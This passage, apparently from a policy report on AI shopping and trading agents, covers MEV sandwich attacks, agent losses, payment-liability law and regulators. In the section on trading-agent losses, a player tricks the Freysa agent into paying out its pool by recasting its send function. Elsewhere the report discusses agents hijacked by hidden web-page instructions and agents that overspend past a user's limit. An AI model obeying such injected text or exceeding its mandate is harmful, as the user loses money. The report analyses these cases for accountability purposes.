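A tighter limit would save more, but the purchase would fail whenever an ordinary trade moved the price slightly. The limit applies to each trade separately, so an agent that made 50 such trades a month could lose 1% on every one, about $5,000 in total, without breaching it. The limit also doesn't protect an agent that buys a worthless token, because it only compares what the agent receives with what the pool quoted.

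*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a trade on 10 May 2025 in which a trader spent 0.83 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, on a token called RATO. A bot bought first, so the trader received 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, or 5.8% fewer. The bot took in about $128.

### How much the bots take

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) described bots on Ethereum bidding against each other in transaction fees to get their trades ahead of other people's. It called the profit available from choosing the order of transactions "miner extractable value" (MEV), because computers called miners chose the order at the time. Validators have since replaced the miners, and the M now usually stands for "maximal".

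The largest recent count of sandwiches comes from Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, who searched six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. On Ethereum they found 1.79 million sandwiches of orders in the public queue, by 195 bots. They were more interested in orders that should have been safe, because the user had sent them privately or because the blockchain's design was supposed to make sandwiches difficult:

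| Blockchain | Sandwiches of protected orders | Bots | Net profit over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | – |

About 11.9 million of the Solana attacks took place between February 2025 and June 2026. If each earned the three-year average of about $12, the bots made nearly $150 million in those 17 months. This estimate is rough because a few large attacks pull up the average, and a typical one earned only about $3 before fees. On Ethereum, five bots that began attacking private orders in August 2025 or later had earned about $289,000 before fees by the end of June 2026.

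Some much larger figures in circulation are wrong. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examines a March 2026 sandwich attack with a displayed profit of $2.36 million. One of the attack's two victims had swapped $625 and lost about $13. The article attributes the error to valuation methods that are unreliable for rarely traded tokens.

### Protection in a market without an operator

Traders and developers have built their own protections. The most popular on Ethereum is a private route, which sends an order directly to the companies that assemble blocks, so bots never see it in the public queue. The share of trades passing through that queue fell from 60% in mid-2023 to less than 20% in mid-2026, according to Heimbach and colleagues. Over those three years, bots sandwiched less than 2% as many private orders as public ones, so the route lowers n, the number of exploitative encounters.

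Private routes can still leak information about orders. Some routes auction the right to trade just after a user's order. Bidders see part of the order, and the user gets a share of the bid. One such auction publishes a scrambled fingerprint of each order. Another shows more detail but mixes real orders with decoys. If a user sends the same order to both, a bot can identify it as real by computing the fingerprint of every order in the second feed and looking for a match in the first. Heimbach and colleagues think this is a plausible explanation for many of the attacks, although their data cannot prove where the bots got their information. Private orders also become public when validators reject the block that contains them, and bots used such blocks to carry out another 2,576 sandwiches.

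Solana has never had a public queue of its own. An add-on used by some validators created one, and its operator, Jito, closed it in March 2024 because it harmed users. Organisations that direct money to Solana's validators then cut off those that seemed to be helping the bots. Daily attacks fell from about 46,000 in the second half of 2024 to about 20,000 after the last round of removals in October 2025. The remaining bots began to place their two trades in different blocks, and some split a sale into several parts or used a second account to hide the connection.

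A protective label can also be misleading. After a "don't front-run" flag became available, Axiom, a trading app on Solana, attached it to 98.5% of its users' orders that were sandwiched. The flag stops a bot from getting ahead of an order within a particular kind of transaction bundle, but most of the attacks showed no sign of using such a bundle. An agent that relaxes its slippage limit because it sees the flag would be worse off than one that didn't know the flag existed.

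Batch auctions deal with the order of trades more directly. The exchange collects orders for a short time and settles all trades between the same two tokens at one price, so a bot gains no advantage by buying just before the agent. But the agent has to wait for the batch to settle, and it depends on the firms that compete to find the price.

Programmable wallets can enforce spending limits much as card networks do. If the user sets a cap of $500 a day, the blockchain rejects any payment that would exceed it, even if someone has persuaded the agent to make it. Projects also pay outside programmers to audit their code before launch. Researchers have shown that AI models can find exploitable flaws in such code, which helps attackers as well as auditors. But an audit checks only the program the agent trades through, so it can't stop the agent from using a sound program to buy a worthless token.

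### Refunds under x402

Many payments by agents on blockchains are for data or computing, not tokens. In x402, a payment protocol for programs, a server answers a request with a price and an address. Suppose a file of hotel rates costs 5 cents. The agent's wallet signs a permission, valid for a short time, to transfer exactly 5 cents to that address. A payment service checks the permission and submits it to the blockchain, and the server then releases the file.

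The signature prevents the seller from taking $5 instead of 5 cents. But if the file is empty, the basic form of x402 gives the buyer no way to reverse the payment. The seller can choose to return the money as a new payment. A marketplace can also add an escrow service that holds the payment until the file passes a check, but both sides then have to trust whoever decides disputes.

Being unable to reverse a 5-cent payment matters little, since few people would dispute one even if they had paid by card. The danger is repetition, because an agent that buys 20,000 empty files at that price loses $1,000. For payments this small, a cap on total spending protects the agent better than a right to a refund on each one.

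### How trading agents have lost money

Freysa, an AI agent launched in November 2024, controlled a pool of money and was instructed never to give it away. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and most of the fees went into the pool. After 481 attempts had failed, a player convinced Freysa that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and won about $47,000. The player manipulated Freysa, but this was part of a game whose players had agreed to such manipulation.

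AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost about $106,000 in March 2025 when someone broke into its operators' control dashboard and queued instructions to send the money. Because the attack relied on stolen access, a perfectly coherent and sceptical agent would have lost just as much.

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. Finder warns that users are responsible for such errors. A wallet limit could have stopped the payment, even with the same bot.

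The largest loss hit JaredFromSubway, the best-known sandwich bot on Ethereum, which made money at the expense of other traders. In June 2026 an attacker tricked it into approving the attacker's programs to spend its tokens and took about $7.5 million, as The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports. The bait included 66 fake tokens that imitated well-known ones, according to BeInCrypto's *Ethereum’s Most Notorious MEV Bot Loses $7.5 Million in On-Chain Honeypot Trap*. The security firm Blockaid found no flaw in the bot's code and no stolen key. The bot consistently pursued profit, and the attacker exploited this by giving it false information about where profit was available.

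None of these four losses came from inconsistent preferences, but that doesn't show such losses are rare. They are harder to notice than a $7.5 million theft that makes the news, because an agent that slowly loses money by trading in circles looks like any other customer who pays a little too much.

### What the courts have decided

Two American criminal cases have tested whether exploiting a trading program is fraud. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of a token called MNGO and used his inflated holdings as security to borrow about $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform run by software. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with the platform's users. A jury convicted him in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in 2025. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains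 that prosecutors brought the manipulation charges in the wrong place and did not prove that Eisenberg made a false statement, which wire fraud requires.

The ruling does not make a trick legal just because the software permits it. WilmerHale points out that the judge considered Mango's design only when assessing what happened on Mango, and judged Eisenberg's trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market. Prosecutors have appealed the wire-fraud acquittal, arguing that the judge ignored critical evidence, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

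In the second case, the victims were themselves MEV bots. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million from them in 12 seconds. The brothers ran an Ethereum validator and sent out orders as bait. The bots bought ahead of these orders to resell at a profit. The brothers then used a flaw in the software that supplies validators with blocks to see those purchases early and rearrange the transactions, which left the bots holding tokens they could not sell.

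The brothers' trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026 (Toon, *Code is Law*, 2026). She found that prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation, though she accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of the software's design. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", lacking the safeguards of regulated markets. She ruled only on the charges in that case, not on whether the brothers had behaved morally or committed some other crime.

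This reasoning is bad for anyone whose agent trades there, because a counterparty in a market without terms of use has fewer promises to break, which makes fraud harder to prove. But a token that imitates a well-known stablecoin looks more like a false statement than a rearranged block does, so the person who emptied JaredFromSubway might have a weaker defence than the Peraire-Buenos had. Someone would have to find that person first, though, and The Block reports that 1,000 ETH of the proceeds went through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from.

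### Has the harsher market produced more coherent agents?

If losses push agents toward coherence, crypto markets should be a good place to see it, because bots there lose real money quickly and nobody compensates them. The bots have changed, but mostly in speed, access and concealment. On Tron, where orders are supposed to run in order of arrival, the bots probably win by reacting faster. The seven bots that attacked private orders on Ethereum all seem to belong to one operator, who replaced one with another as the private routes changed.

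The high success rates of these bots are also weak evidence. Between 88% and 97% of the sandwiches in the table were profitable, depending on the blockchain, but Heimbach and colleagues counted only bots that had made at least 100 sandwiches and profited on at least 60% of them. This filter sensibly excludes ordinary traders, but it also leaves out bots that failed early. Luck can also produce long winning streaks. If 1,000 bots each had an even chance of making a profit in any month, about 16 of them would make money six months in a row without having learned anything.

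A sandwich bot may also have been coherent from the start, rather than becoming coherent through market pressure. Its programmer gives it one aim, such as ending each trade with more ETH, and that aim ranks every outcome. An agent that chooses between headphones, or balances a user's savings against the user's dislike of risk, has more room for conflict among its aims.

Consistency can even help an attacker. On Base, three wallets followed a script that spent a similar amount on a different token about every two minutes, more than 230 times in all. A bot learned the routine and placed its trades around the next purchase without needing to see the order. The wallets' weakness was that they were predictable, and nothing in the pattern suggests that they had conflicting preferences. Varying the time and size of their trades would have protected them better than any improvement in how they ranked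 outcomes.

*Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that 40% of sandwich victims moved to private routes within 60 days, according to Heimbach and colleagues' summary, so losses do change the behaviour of at least some traders. But a trader who changes route keeps the same preferences, and may be just as easy to exploit if the new route leaks. One address was sandwiched 28 times on private routes in November and December 2024.

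Blockchains record every trade, so researchers could gather better evidence. They could look for agents caught in money pumps, meaning agents that trade tokens in a circle and end each cycle with less even though prices haven't changed. They could then follow each agent, including those that go broke, to see whether its cycles become rarer after losses. If they do, researchers could check whether someone changed the agent's preferences or a wallet limit began to block the trades. Nobody seems to have done this yet. So far, crypto markets offer good evidence that losses make traders faster, more secretive and more inclined to trade through private routes, but very little evidence that losses make them coherent.

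## Who pays when an agent is exploited or exceeds its instructions

On a blockchain, the loss usually stays with whoever sent the money. A card payment also involves the user's bank, the shop, the shop's payment processor and a card network, and rules older than AI agents decide which of them pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a user in the US has stored a card with an agent, and one of four things happens:

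- Stolen card: a thief copies the card details from the agent's software and orders a $900 television online.
- Overspending: the user allows $420 for a dishwasher, and the agent pays $1,200 at a shop that doesn't check mandates.
- Deception: the agent stays within the $420 but pays $400, because the shop falsely claims to have only one dishwasher left. A rival charges $320.
- Poor choice: the agent pays the same $400 to an honest shop because it didn't look any further.

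### Paying by credit card

Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use as use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The thief fits that definition, so the user owes at most $50 for the television, and nothing if the thief only typed the card number into a website. In court, the card issuer has the burden of proof, according to the statute's text on GovInfo.

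The overspent money is much harder to recover. When a cardholder lends a card to a relative or colleague who spends more than agreed, the CFPB's commentary makes the cardholder liable for the purchase unless the cardholder had already told the issuer that this person may no longer use the card. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to an agent, so a user who wants to cut off an agent should tell the bank as well as delete the card from the app.

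Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute "billing errors", which the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* defines to include charges for goods that never arrive, arrive late, or differ from what the parties agreed. The user has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to complain in writing, and can withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates, which may take up to 90 days. This doesn't help the deceived agent's user, who received the dishwasher the agent ordered, or a user whose agent orders ten dishwashers by mistake and receives all ten.

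The deceived agent's user has a better route, which is to raise with the card issuer most of the complaints a buyer could raise against the shop. The user must first try to settle with the shop. The purchase must exceed $50 and have been made in the user's home state or within 100 miles of home, and state law decides where an online purchase happens. The right covers only what the user still owes on that purchase, and it excludes tort claims, such as a claim for damages for fraud. The user would therefore do better to argue that the false stock notice entitles them to cancel the contract. A user whose agent merely chose badly has no complaint against the shop to raise with the issuer.

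British credit-card holders have a simpler version of this right. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card company shares the shop's liability for breach of contract or misrepresentation on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, wherever the shop is. The user would still have to show that lying to an agent counts as misrepresentation.

### Paying by debit card

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a user's share of the loss from a stolen debit card to $50 if the user tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and to $500 if the user takes longer. A user who doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it can also owe the full amount of later transfers that a prompt report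 would have prevented. If a thief takes $20 a day and the user reports it 100 days after the bank sends that statement, the last 40 days alone could cost the user $800. An agent that manages the user's inbox could make the 60-day deadline easy to miss.

Debit-card users also have fewer rights to dispute what they bought. Regulation E does not cover most disputes about the quality of goods, according to *The Case of the Not as Described Frog*, an article by the US law firm FBT Gibbons. The user deceived into paying $400 therefore has no federal right to recover it from the bank, and the money has already left the account.

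The commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* is as strict about overspending as the credit-card rule is. A consumer who gives someone a card or code is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given, again unless the consumer had warned the bank. But the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so a user could argue that this liability rule doesn't apply to software.

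This argument probably doesn't help the user. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the payment, and a payment made by the account holder isn't unauthorised. If the company running the agent made the payment, the exception applies because the user gave that company the card. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as its user's tool, which supports the first reading, although that case concerned an anti-hacking law.

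Liability is harder to determine when an agent is hijacked, for example by an instruction hidden in a web page that makes it pay a criminal. Both regulations treat a payment as unauthorised if the person making it got the card from the consumer through fraud, but this criminal never had the card. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, raises the question of compromised agents but does not answer it.

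### Chargebacks

The card networks' rules go further than federal law. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised use, so a user who reports a stolen debit card will usually owe nothing. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that merchants help pay for these protections through card fees.

A chargeback moves the loss from the user's bank to the shop. The user disputes a payment, and their bank takes the money back through the shop's bank, giving a reason the card network recognises, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence that the sale was valid, such as a delivery record. If the banks still disagree, the network decides. When someone uses stolen card details online, the shop usually bears the loss, unless it used an extra identity check that shifts the loss to the cardholder's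 bank. FBT Gibbons describes chargebacks as limited, discretionary remedies, so a user can't be sure of getting one.

| Case | Credit card | Debit card | Who probably ends up paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card | User owes nothing for online use | User may owe $50, $500 or more by law, but usually nothing under network rules | The shop or a bank |
| Overspending | User is liable, unless the issuer already had notice | User is liable, unless the bank already had notice | The user |
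| Deception | User may be able to raise the false notice against the issuer | No federal right against the bank | The user, unless the shop refunds the money |
| Poor choice | No right | No right | The user |

None of these rules makes the agent provider pay, and they leave room for dispute about what counts as unauthorised. *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, gives the example of an agent that buys a more expensive product because it misunderstood its user. The user may call the charge unauthorised, while the bank and the shop consider it valid. Shops also worry about these disputes. In a presentation to an association of online merchants, Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026) identified honest mistakes, confused cardholders and buyer's remorse as a bigger problem than traditional fraud.

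Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that the network rules for such disputes "are not fully formed yet". EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains the technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework for agents' card payments on 1 September. A key concern is how to establish that a consumer delegated a purchase, particularly when the permission lasts for some time. A bank needs evidence of the delegation to settle a dispute over a $420 limit, but that evidence doesn't determine who should pay when the agent exceeded the limit.

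### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

Britain has already had to decide who pays when someone is tricked into authorising a payment, typically to a criminal posing as a builder or a bank employee. Because the victim had authorised the payment, for years a refund depended largely on the bank's own policy or a voluntary code. Users of the American payment service Zelle had similar disputes with their banks, and Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) expects AI agents to cause more of these disputes.

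Since 7 October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most of these victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money can deduct an excess of up to £100, unless the customer is vulnerable. It normally has five business days to pay, or up to 35 if it needs more information. It then recovers half from the firm that received the money.

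Someone tricked into transferring £2,000 to a fake shop would therefore get back at least £1,900, and each firm would pay £950. The receiving firm shares the cost because it gave the criminal an account and is best placed to notice problems with that account.

A firm can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud, waited more than 13 months to claim, or was grossly negligent, though the negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers. The rule also excludes card payments, transfers abroad and ordinary disputes with genuine sellers. The deceived agent's user would get nothing under it, even if they had paid by bank transfer, because the shop is real and the dishwasher arrived. The user would have a stronger claim if the shop were fake and delivered nothing, but the bank might object that the criminal had deceived the agent and not the customer.

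In the first nine months, firms returned about £112 million, or 88% of the eligible money victims lost, according to the regulator. In 2023, victims recovered roughly two-thirds of their losses, though that figure doesn't cover exactly the same cases.

Critics had warned that people would take less care if they knew they would get their money back (moral hazard). The evidence so far is mixed. In the first half of 2025, the trade body UK Finance counted 8% fewer cases than a year earlier, but total losses rose 12% to £257.5 million, so the average loss rose about 22%. If customers had become much more careless, the number of cases should have risen. But banks were also tightening their checks, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

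For agents, the most useful part of the British rule is that the victim gets the refund first and the companies divide the cost afterwards. A user whose agent has lost $780 shouldn't have to work out whether the model, the wallet or the shop was at fault before getting the money back.

### The argument in late 2026

In June 2026, New York's acting financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, said she wanted to keep long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026). The same month, U.S. Representative Bill Foster questioned whether the law was ready for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong (Bank Policy Institute, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

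A coalition of global banks has warned that shopping agents could expose card details, weaken payment security and outpace consumer protection (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 24 September 2026). Banks have an interest in this because customers who lose money call their bank first. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are already trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts.

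The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, held a panel on the question in November. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. In the overspending case, this would move the loss from the user to the provider. This proposal wouldn't cover the $400 that the agent paid because of a false notice, since that agent followed its instructions.

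FIS, which supplies payment technology to banks, took a different position at a House hearing on 2 December. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports that FIS wants the rules of whichever payment system the agent used to decide who is liable. Those rules already exist, but they usually make the user liable for overspending, and liability would depend on how the agent paid. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to move payments to cheaper systems that lack card protections, including ones based on stablecoins. An agent could then save its user a dollar in fees, but the user would lose the right to dispute a $400 purchase. Restricting an agent to a credit card is safer until the law is clearer.

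### What providers promise

A user can also try to claim from the provider, but the contract usually limits such claims. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, supplied its services "as is" and limited the company's liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under such a clause, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if the agent had overspent by $780.

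Courts don't enforce every clause of this kind, and EU and UK law restrict unfair terms in consumer contracts. But few people will sue over $780. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association meeting doubted that many consumers would sue providers over small losses, partly because arbitration clauses often prevent them from suing as a group. Product-liability law is a poor substitute for these lawsuits. The EU's new directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for overpaying for a dishwasher.

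Providers have a case for limiting their liability. An instruction such as "get me a good dishwasher for about $400" leaves room for honest disagreement over whether $450 is too much. A user who regrets a purchase could claim that the agent misunderstood, and the provider would find it hard to prove otherwise. The provider may also earn only a small monthly fee from someone whose agent spends thousands of dollars. Some participants at the bankers' meeting warned that early regulation could stifle innovation, and some doubted that shifting liability would make companies behave better.

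These are good reasons not to make providers pay for every disappointing purchase. They are much weaker when the user set a firm limit of $420 and the agent paid $1,200, because ordinary software can check the price against the limit before it releases a card.

### Who should pay

Economists who study liability often favour placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. It also matters who can insure against the loss and who has evidence of what happened.

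| Who might pay | Can they prevent the loss cheaply? | Can they insure it? | What evidence do they have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Partly, by setting limits and choosing a safe payment method | Poorly, because one household bears the whole loss | The instruction, but seldom the agent's full log |
| User's bank | Partly, by stopping unusual payments | Yes, across many customers | The payment, but often not the instruction |
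| Shop | Yes, if its own false claim caused the loss | Yes, if it is large | The product page and the order |
| Agent provider | Yes, if the agent broke a clear limit | Yes, unless one fault affects many users at once | The instruction and the agent's log |

The provider is the best candidate to cover the loss in the overspending case. Suppose it has a million users and each has a one-in-1,000 chance a month of losing $780 this way. The provider would expect to pay $780,000 a month, or 78 cents per user. If the losses were independent, the monthly total would rarely differ from $780,000 by more than about $50,000, so the provider could add the cost to its subscription price.

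The losses may not be independent, however, because all the agents run the same model. If a faulty update made 2% of them overspend in one night, the provider would owe $15.6 million, as much as in 20 normal months. A small provider could go bankrupt without repaying its users. One participant at the bankers' meeting proposed that states license AI providers and require surety bonds, which would pay customers if a provider couldn't. But the white paper notes that getting licensed in 49 states can cost a money-transfer company $1 million or more and take two years or longer.

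The provider also holds the best evidence and has a reason to interpret it in its own favour. The law could handle this as it does for credit cards, by making the provider prove that the agent stayed within its instructions. A provider that had kept no log would then lose the dispute. A signed mandate would help both sides by establishing the agent's limit.

When a shop deceives an agent, the shop should bear the loss, because it can prevent the loss at no cost by not lying. Agents should save a copy of the page with every order, since the user or provider would need it to prove the lie. If the shop has disappeared, the British approach suggests charging part of the loss to the payment firm that accepted the shop as a customer, and the rest could fall on the provider or the user's bank.

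The present rules for stolen cards work reasonably well, although a provider that stored the details carelessly should reimburse whoever bore the loss. The user should bear only the loss from the agent's poor choice, and any ordinary right to return the dishwasher should still apply. Nobody lied, the agent kept to its limit, and making the provider refund the difference whenever a better price was available would amount to requiring a price guarantee. Some providers may choose to offer one for a higher subscription price.

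## Who writes the rules and who enforces them

In most countries, making an agent provider pay when its agent breaks a clear limit would require a new rule. A legislature could pass one, a card network could put one in its contracts, and a provider could adopt one immediately by changing its own terms. These three differ in how much of a bad purchase they can see and in what they gain by stopping it.

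| Body | What it can see | What it can forbid | How fast it acts | Whom it answers to | Whose interests it shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Evidence from regulators, companies and campaigners | Almost anything within its territory | Years | Voters | Its voters and whoever lobbies it well |
| Consumer authority | Complaints, public web pages, documents it demands | Unfair treatment of consumers | Months to years | Government and courts | Consumers |
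| Financial regulator | Licensed firms' records | Unlicensed financial services, careless conduct by licensed firms | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Parliament and courts | Consumers and the financial system |
| Card network | Payments and disputes, but not the shop's page | Use of its cards | Days to cut off a shop, months to change a rule | Shareholders | Banks, and anyone who gains from more card spending |
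| Marketplace | Listings, sales and complaints on its own site | Selling there | Minutes to days | Its owners | Sellers and advertisers, and buyers who might leave |
| Agent provider | The user's instruction, the pages the agent read, the agent's log | Anything its own agent does | Hours | Its owners | Users who subscribe, or shops that pay commission |
| Protocol designer | Faults in the specification, but few real purchases | Messages that break the standard | Months, then however long adoption takes | Member companies | Companies that build on the standard |

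The provider sees the most and can act within hours, but it may earn a commission on the purchase it should prevent. A consumer authority doesn't have that conflict of interest, though it may not hear about the problem for months.

### Fines in London and Brussels

Since April 2025 the CMA, the UK's consumer authority, has been able to decide without first going to court that a business has broken consumer law. It can fine the business up to 10% of its global annual turnover, including for what its AI agents do, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes.

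The fines so far have been much smaller. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counts 20 investigations since the powers began. Between April and mid-October 2026, the CMA settled seven cases, imposed just over £11.8 million in fines and ordered about £2.3 million in redress for consumers. One settlement was with Marks Electrical, an online household appliance shop. According to its *Conclusion of CMA Investigation*, the case concerned how its checkout presented optional paid services between April and November 2025. The company settled in June 2026, paying a £0.7 million penalty and about £0.6 million to customers. The settlement came seven months after the conduct ended, which is quick for a legal case. But AI companies may update a shopping agent's model several times in that period, and each update can change which tricks work on it.

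The CMA also uses its own AI agents to look for breaches. They could catch some breaches that go unreported because the buyer never saw the shop's page, provided the shop can't tell the CMA's agents from ordinary shopping agents. If it can, it could show the CMA a page that follows the rules and show other agents one that doesn't.

Talking to a provider before launch is faster than fining it. Meta released its agent Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, after several weeks of discussions with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA (2026) reported that Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers, and promised to review how Muse works in practice. The CMA didn't publish the changes, so other providers can't copy them.

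This approach works only if providers come forward. The CMA coordinates with the regulators of finance, data protection and communications through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 16 November the four sent ministers a joint letter about personal AI agents, complaining that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The forum has no power to break the deadlock if the four regulators disagree about an agent (Rijo, 2026, *DRCF*).

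National authorities enforce consumer rules in the EU. The European Commission helps them coordinate but can't enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). A second proposal, published alongside the Digital Fairness Act, would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases directly and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the main reason for replacing the old directive with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, without national laws to implement them. When national authorities handle a coordinated case, each country would have to allow fines of at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned.

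The maximum fine depends more on which turnover is counted than on the percentage. If a company has €10 billion in worldwide turnover, including €500 million in the countries affected, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, or 6% of worldwide turnover. A national authority limited to 4% of turnover in the affected countries could fine it up to €20 million.

Retailers and campaigners want different things from the EU package. Three retail associations, Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe, asked the European Commission for effective enforcement and no unnecessary new burdens on businesses that already comply. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist of dark patterns but complains that the proposal still leaves people to protect themselves from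 practices that companies design and test for profit. The objection is to Article 17, which would mostly require companies to provide an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay. The Commission had considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people click through.

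The article leaves AI agents for separate treatment, but much of the criticism applies to them too. Article 26 would let users tell an agent never to ask before buying, and a provider that prefers this setting could make the other two settings tedious to use. Sibony and colleagues list Article 29 as an outright ban on conduct that undermines the new duties, including through interface design. It might stop the worst of these practices, but it wouldn't help someone who understood the choice and underestimated the risk. In its advice on Muse, the CMA also leaves work to users, urging them to check their agent's permissions when they sign up and regularly afterwards.

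### When an agent needs a licence

On the day Muse launched, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published guidance on AI agents. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that some agents will need FCA authorisation at launch and others may come to need it later. Whether an agent needs authorisation depends on what it does. An agent that only compares dishwashers probably doesn't. If it also pays from the user's bank account, its provider may be offering a payment service. Arranging a loan for the dishwasher may be credit broking, and telling the user how to invest the money left over may be financial advice.

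Calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt a company from regulation by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), because Parliament and the government decide which activities the FCA regulates. Providing a regulated service without permission is generally a crime in the UK. For some of these services, including investment advice, the customer can also recover money paid under the agreement.

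Licensing a company gives the FCA access to its internal workings that the CMA lacks. The FCA can require records, hold named senior managers responsible, and apply its Consumer Duty, under which firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA expects firms on the other side of the payment, such as banks, to work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed. It also expects them to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liabilities accepting them would create.

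The guidance explains existing duties and adds no refund right for a user whose agent overspends. The FCA says it does not plan extra regulations for AI, but some of the rules it relies on fit agents badly. UK payment rules require "strong customer authentication", such as a code or fingerprint, which Pinsent Masons argues suits people approving payments one at a time better than software making many. The FCA commissioned the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance, and will examine the limits of its remit within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. If the FCA finds a gap, Parliament or the government will have to fill it.

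Licensing can also hurt users. A large company can afford the lawyers, but a small firm offering an independent agent may give up. A larger share of the agents available to users would then come from companies that also sell advertising or goods.

### Card rulebooks and the stockbrokers' regulator

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules through their contracts with banks, and the banks that serve shops copy these rules into their own contracts. A shop that breaks the rules may not have broken any law, but the network can charge the shop's bank a fee, which the bank passes on, and the bank can stop accepting the shop's card payments. Mastercard keeps a list of shops that banks have dropped. A shop normally stays on the list for five years and will struggle to find another bank that will take it.

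A card network's rulebook is in effect private law, with the great advantage over consumer law that it binds shops in any country that want to take cards. To help users whose agents overspend, a network could let them dispute a payment on the ground that "the agent exceeded its signed mandate" and charge the refund to the company that supplied the agent. The network would first need contracts with agent providers, which Mastercard and Visa could require through the registries and credentials they are already building.

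Card networks learn about misconduct by shops mostly through the disputes that cardholders raise. Mastercard has traditionally treated chargebacks as excessive when a shop has at least 100 in a month and they reach 1.5% of its transactions. If a shop makes 10,000 sales a month and deceives 500 agents, it stays below that threshold unless at least 150 users dispute the charge. Most of the affected users won't know that their agent was deceived, and overpaying isn't normally a valid ground for a chargeback.

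Cardholders also have little say in the rules. They aren't parties to the contracts between networks and banks, so they usually can't sue a network for failing to apply its own rulebook. Networks can cut off a recipient without a court ruling, as Visa and Mastercard did in December 2010 when they stopped handling payments to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US diplomatic cables. Networks do have an interest in protecting shoppers, because people who fear losing money use their cards less. That interest weakens when a protection would cost the banks more than the extra spending brings in.

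FINRA, the US body that can cancel clearly erroneous securities trades, is a private organisation funded by the brokers it regulates. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. FINRA writes detailed rules and can fine members or bar them from the industry, but the SEC must approve most of its rule changes and publishes them for comment. A broker can appeal against a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

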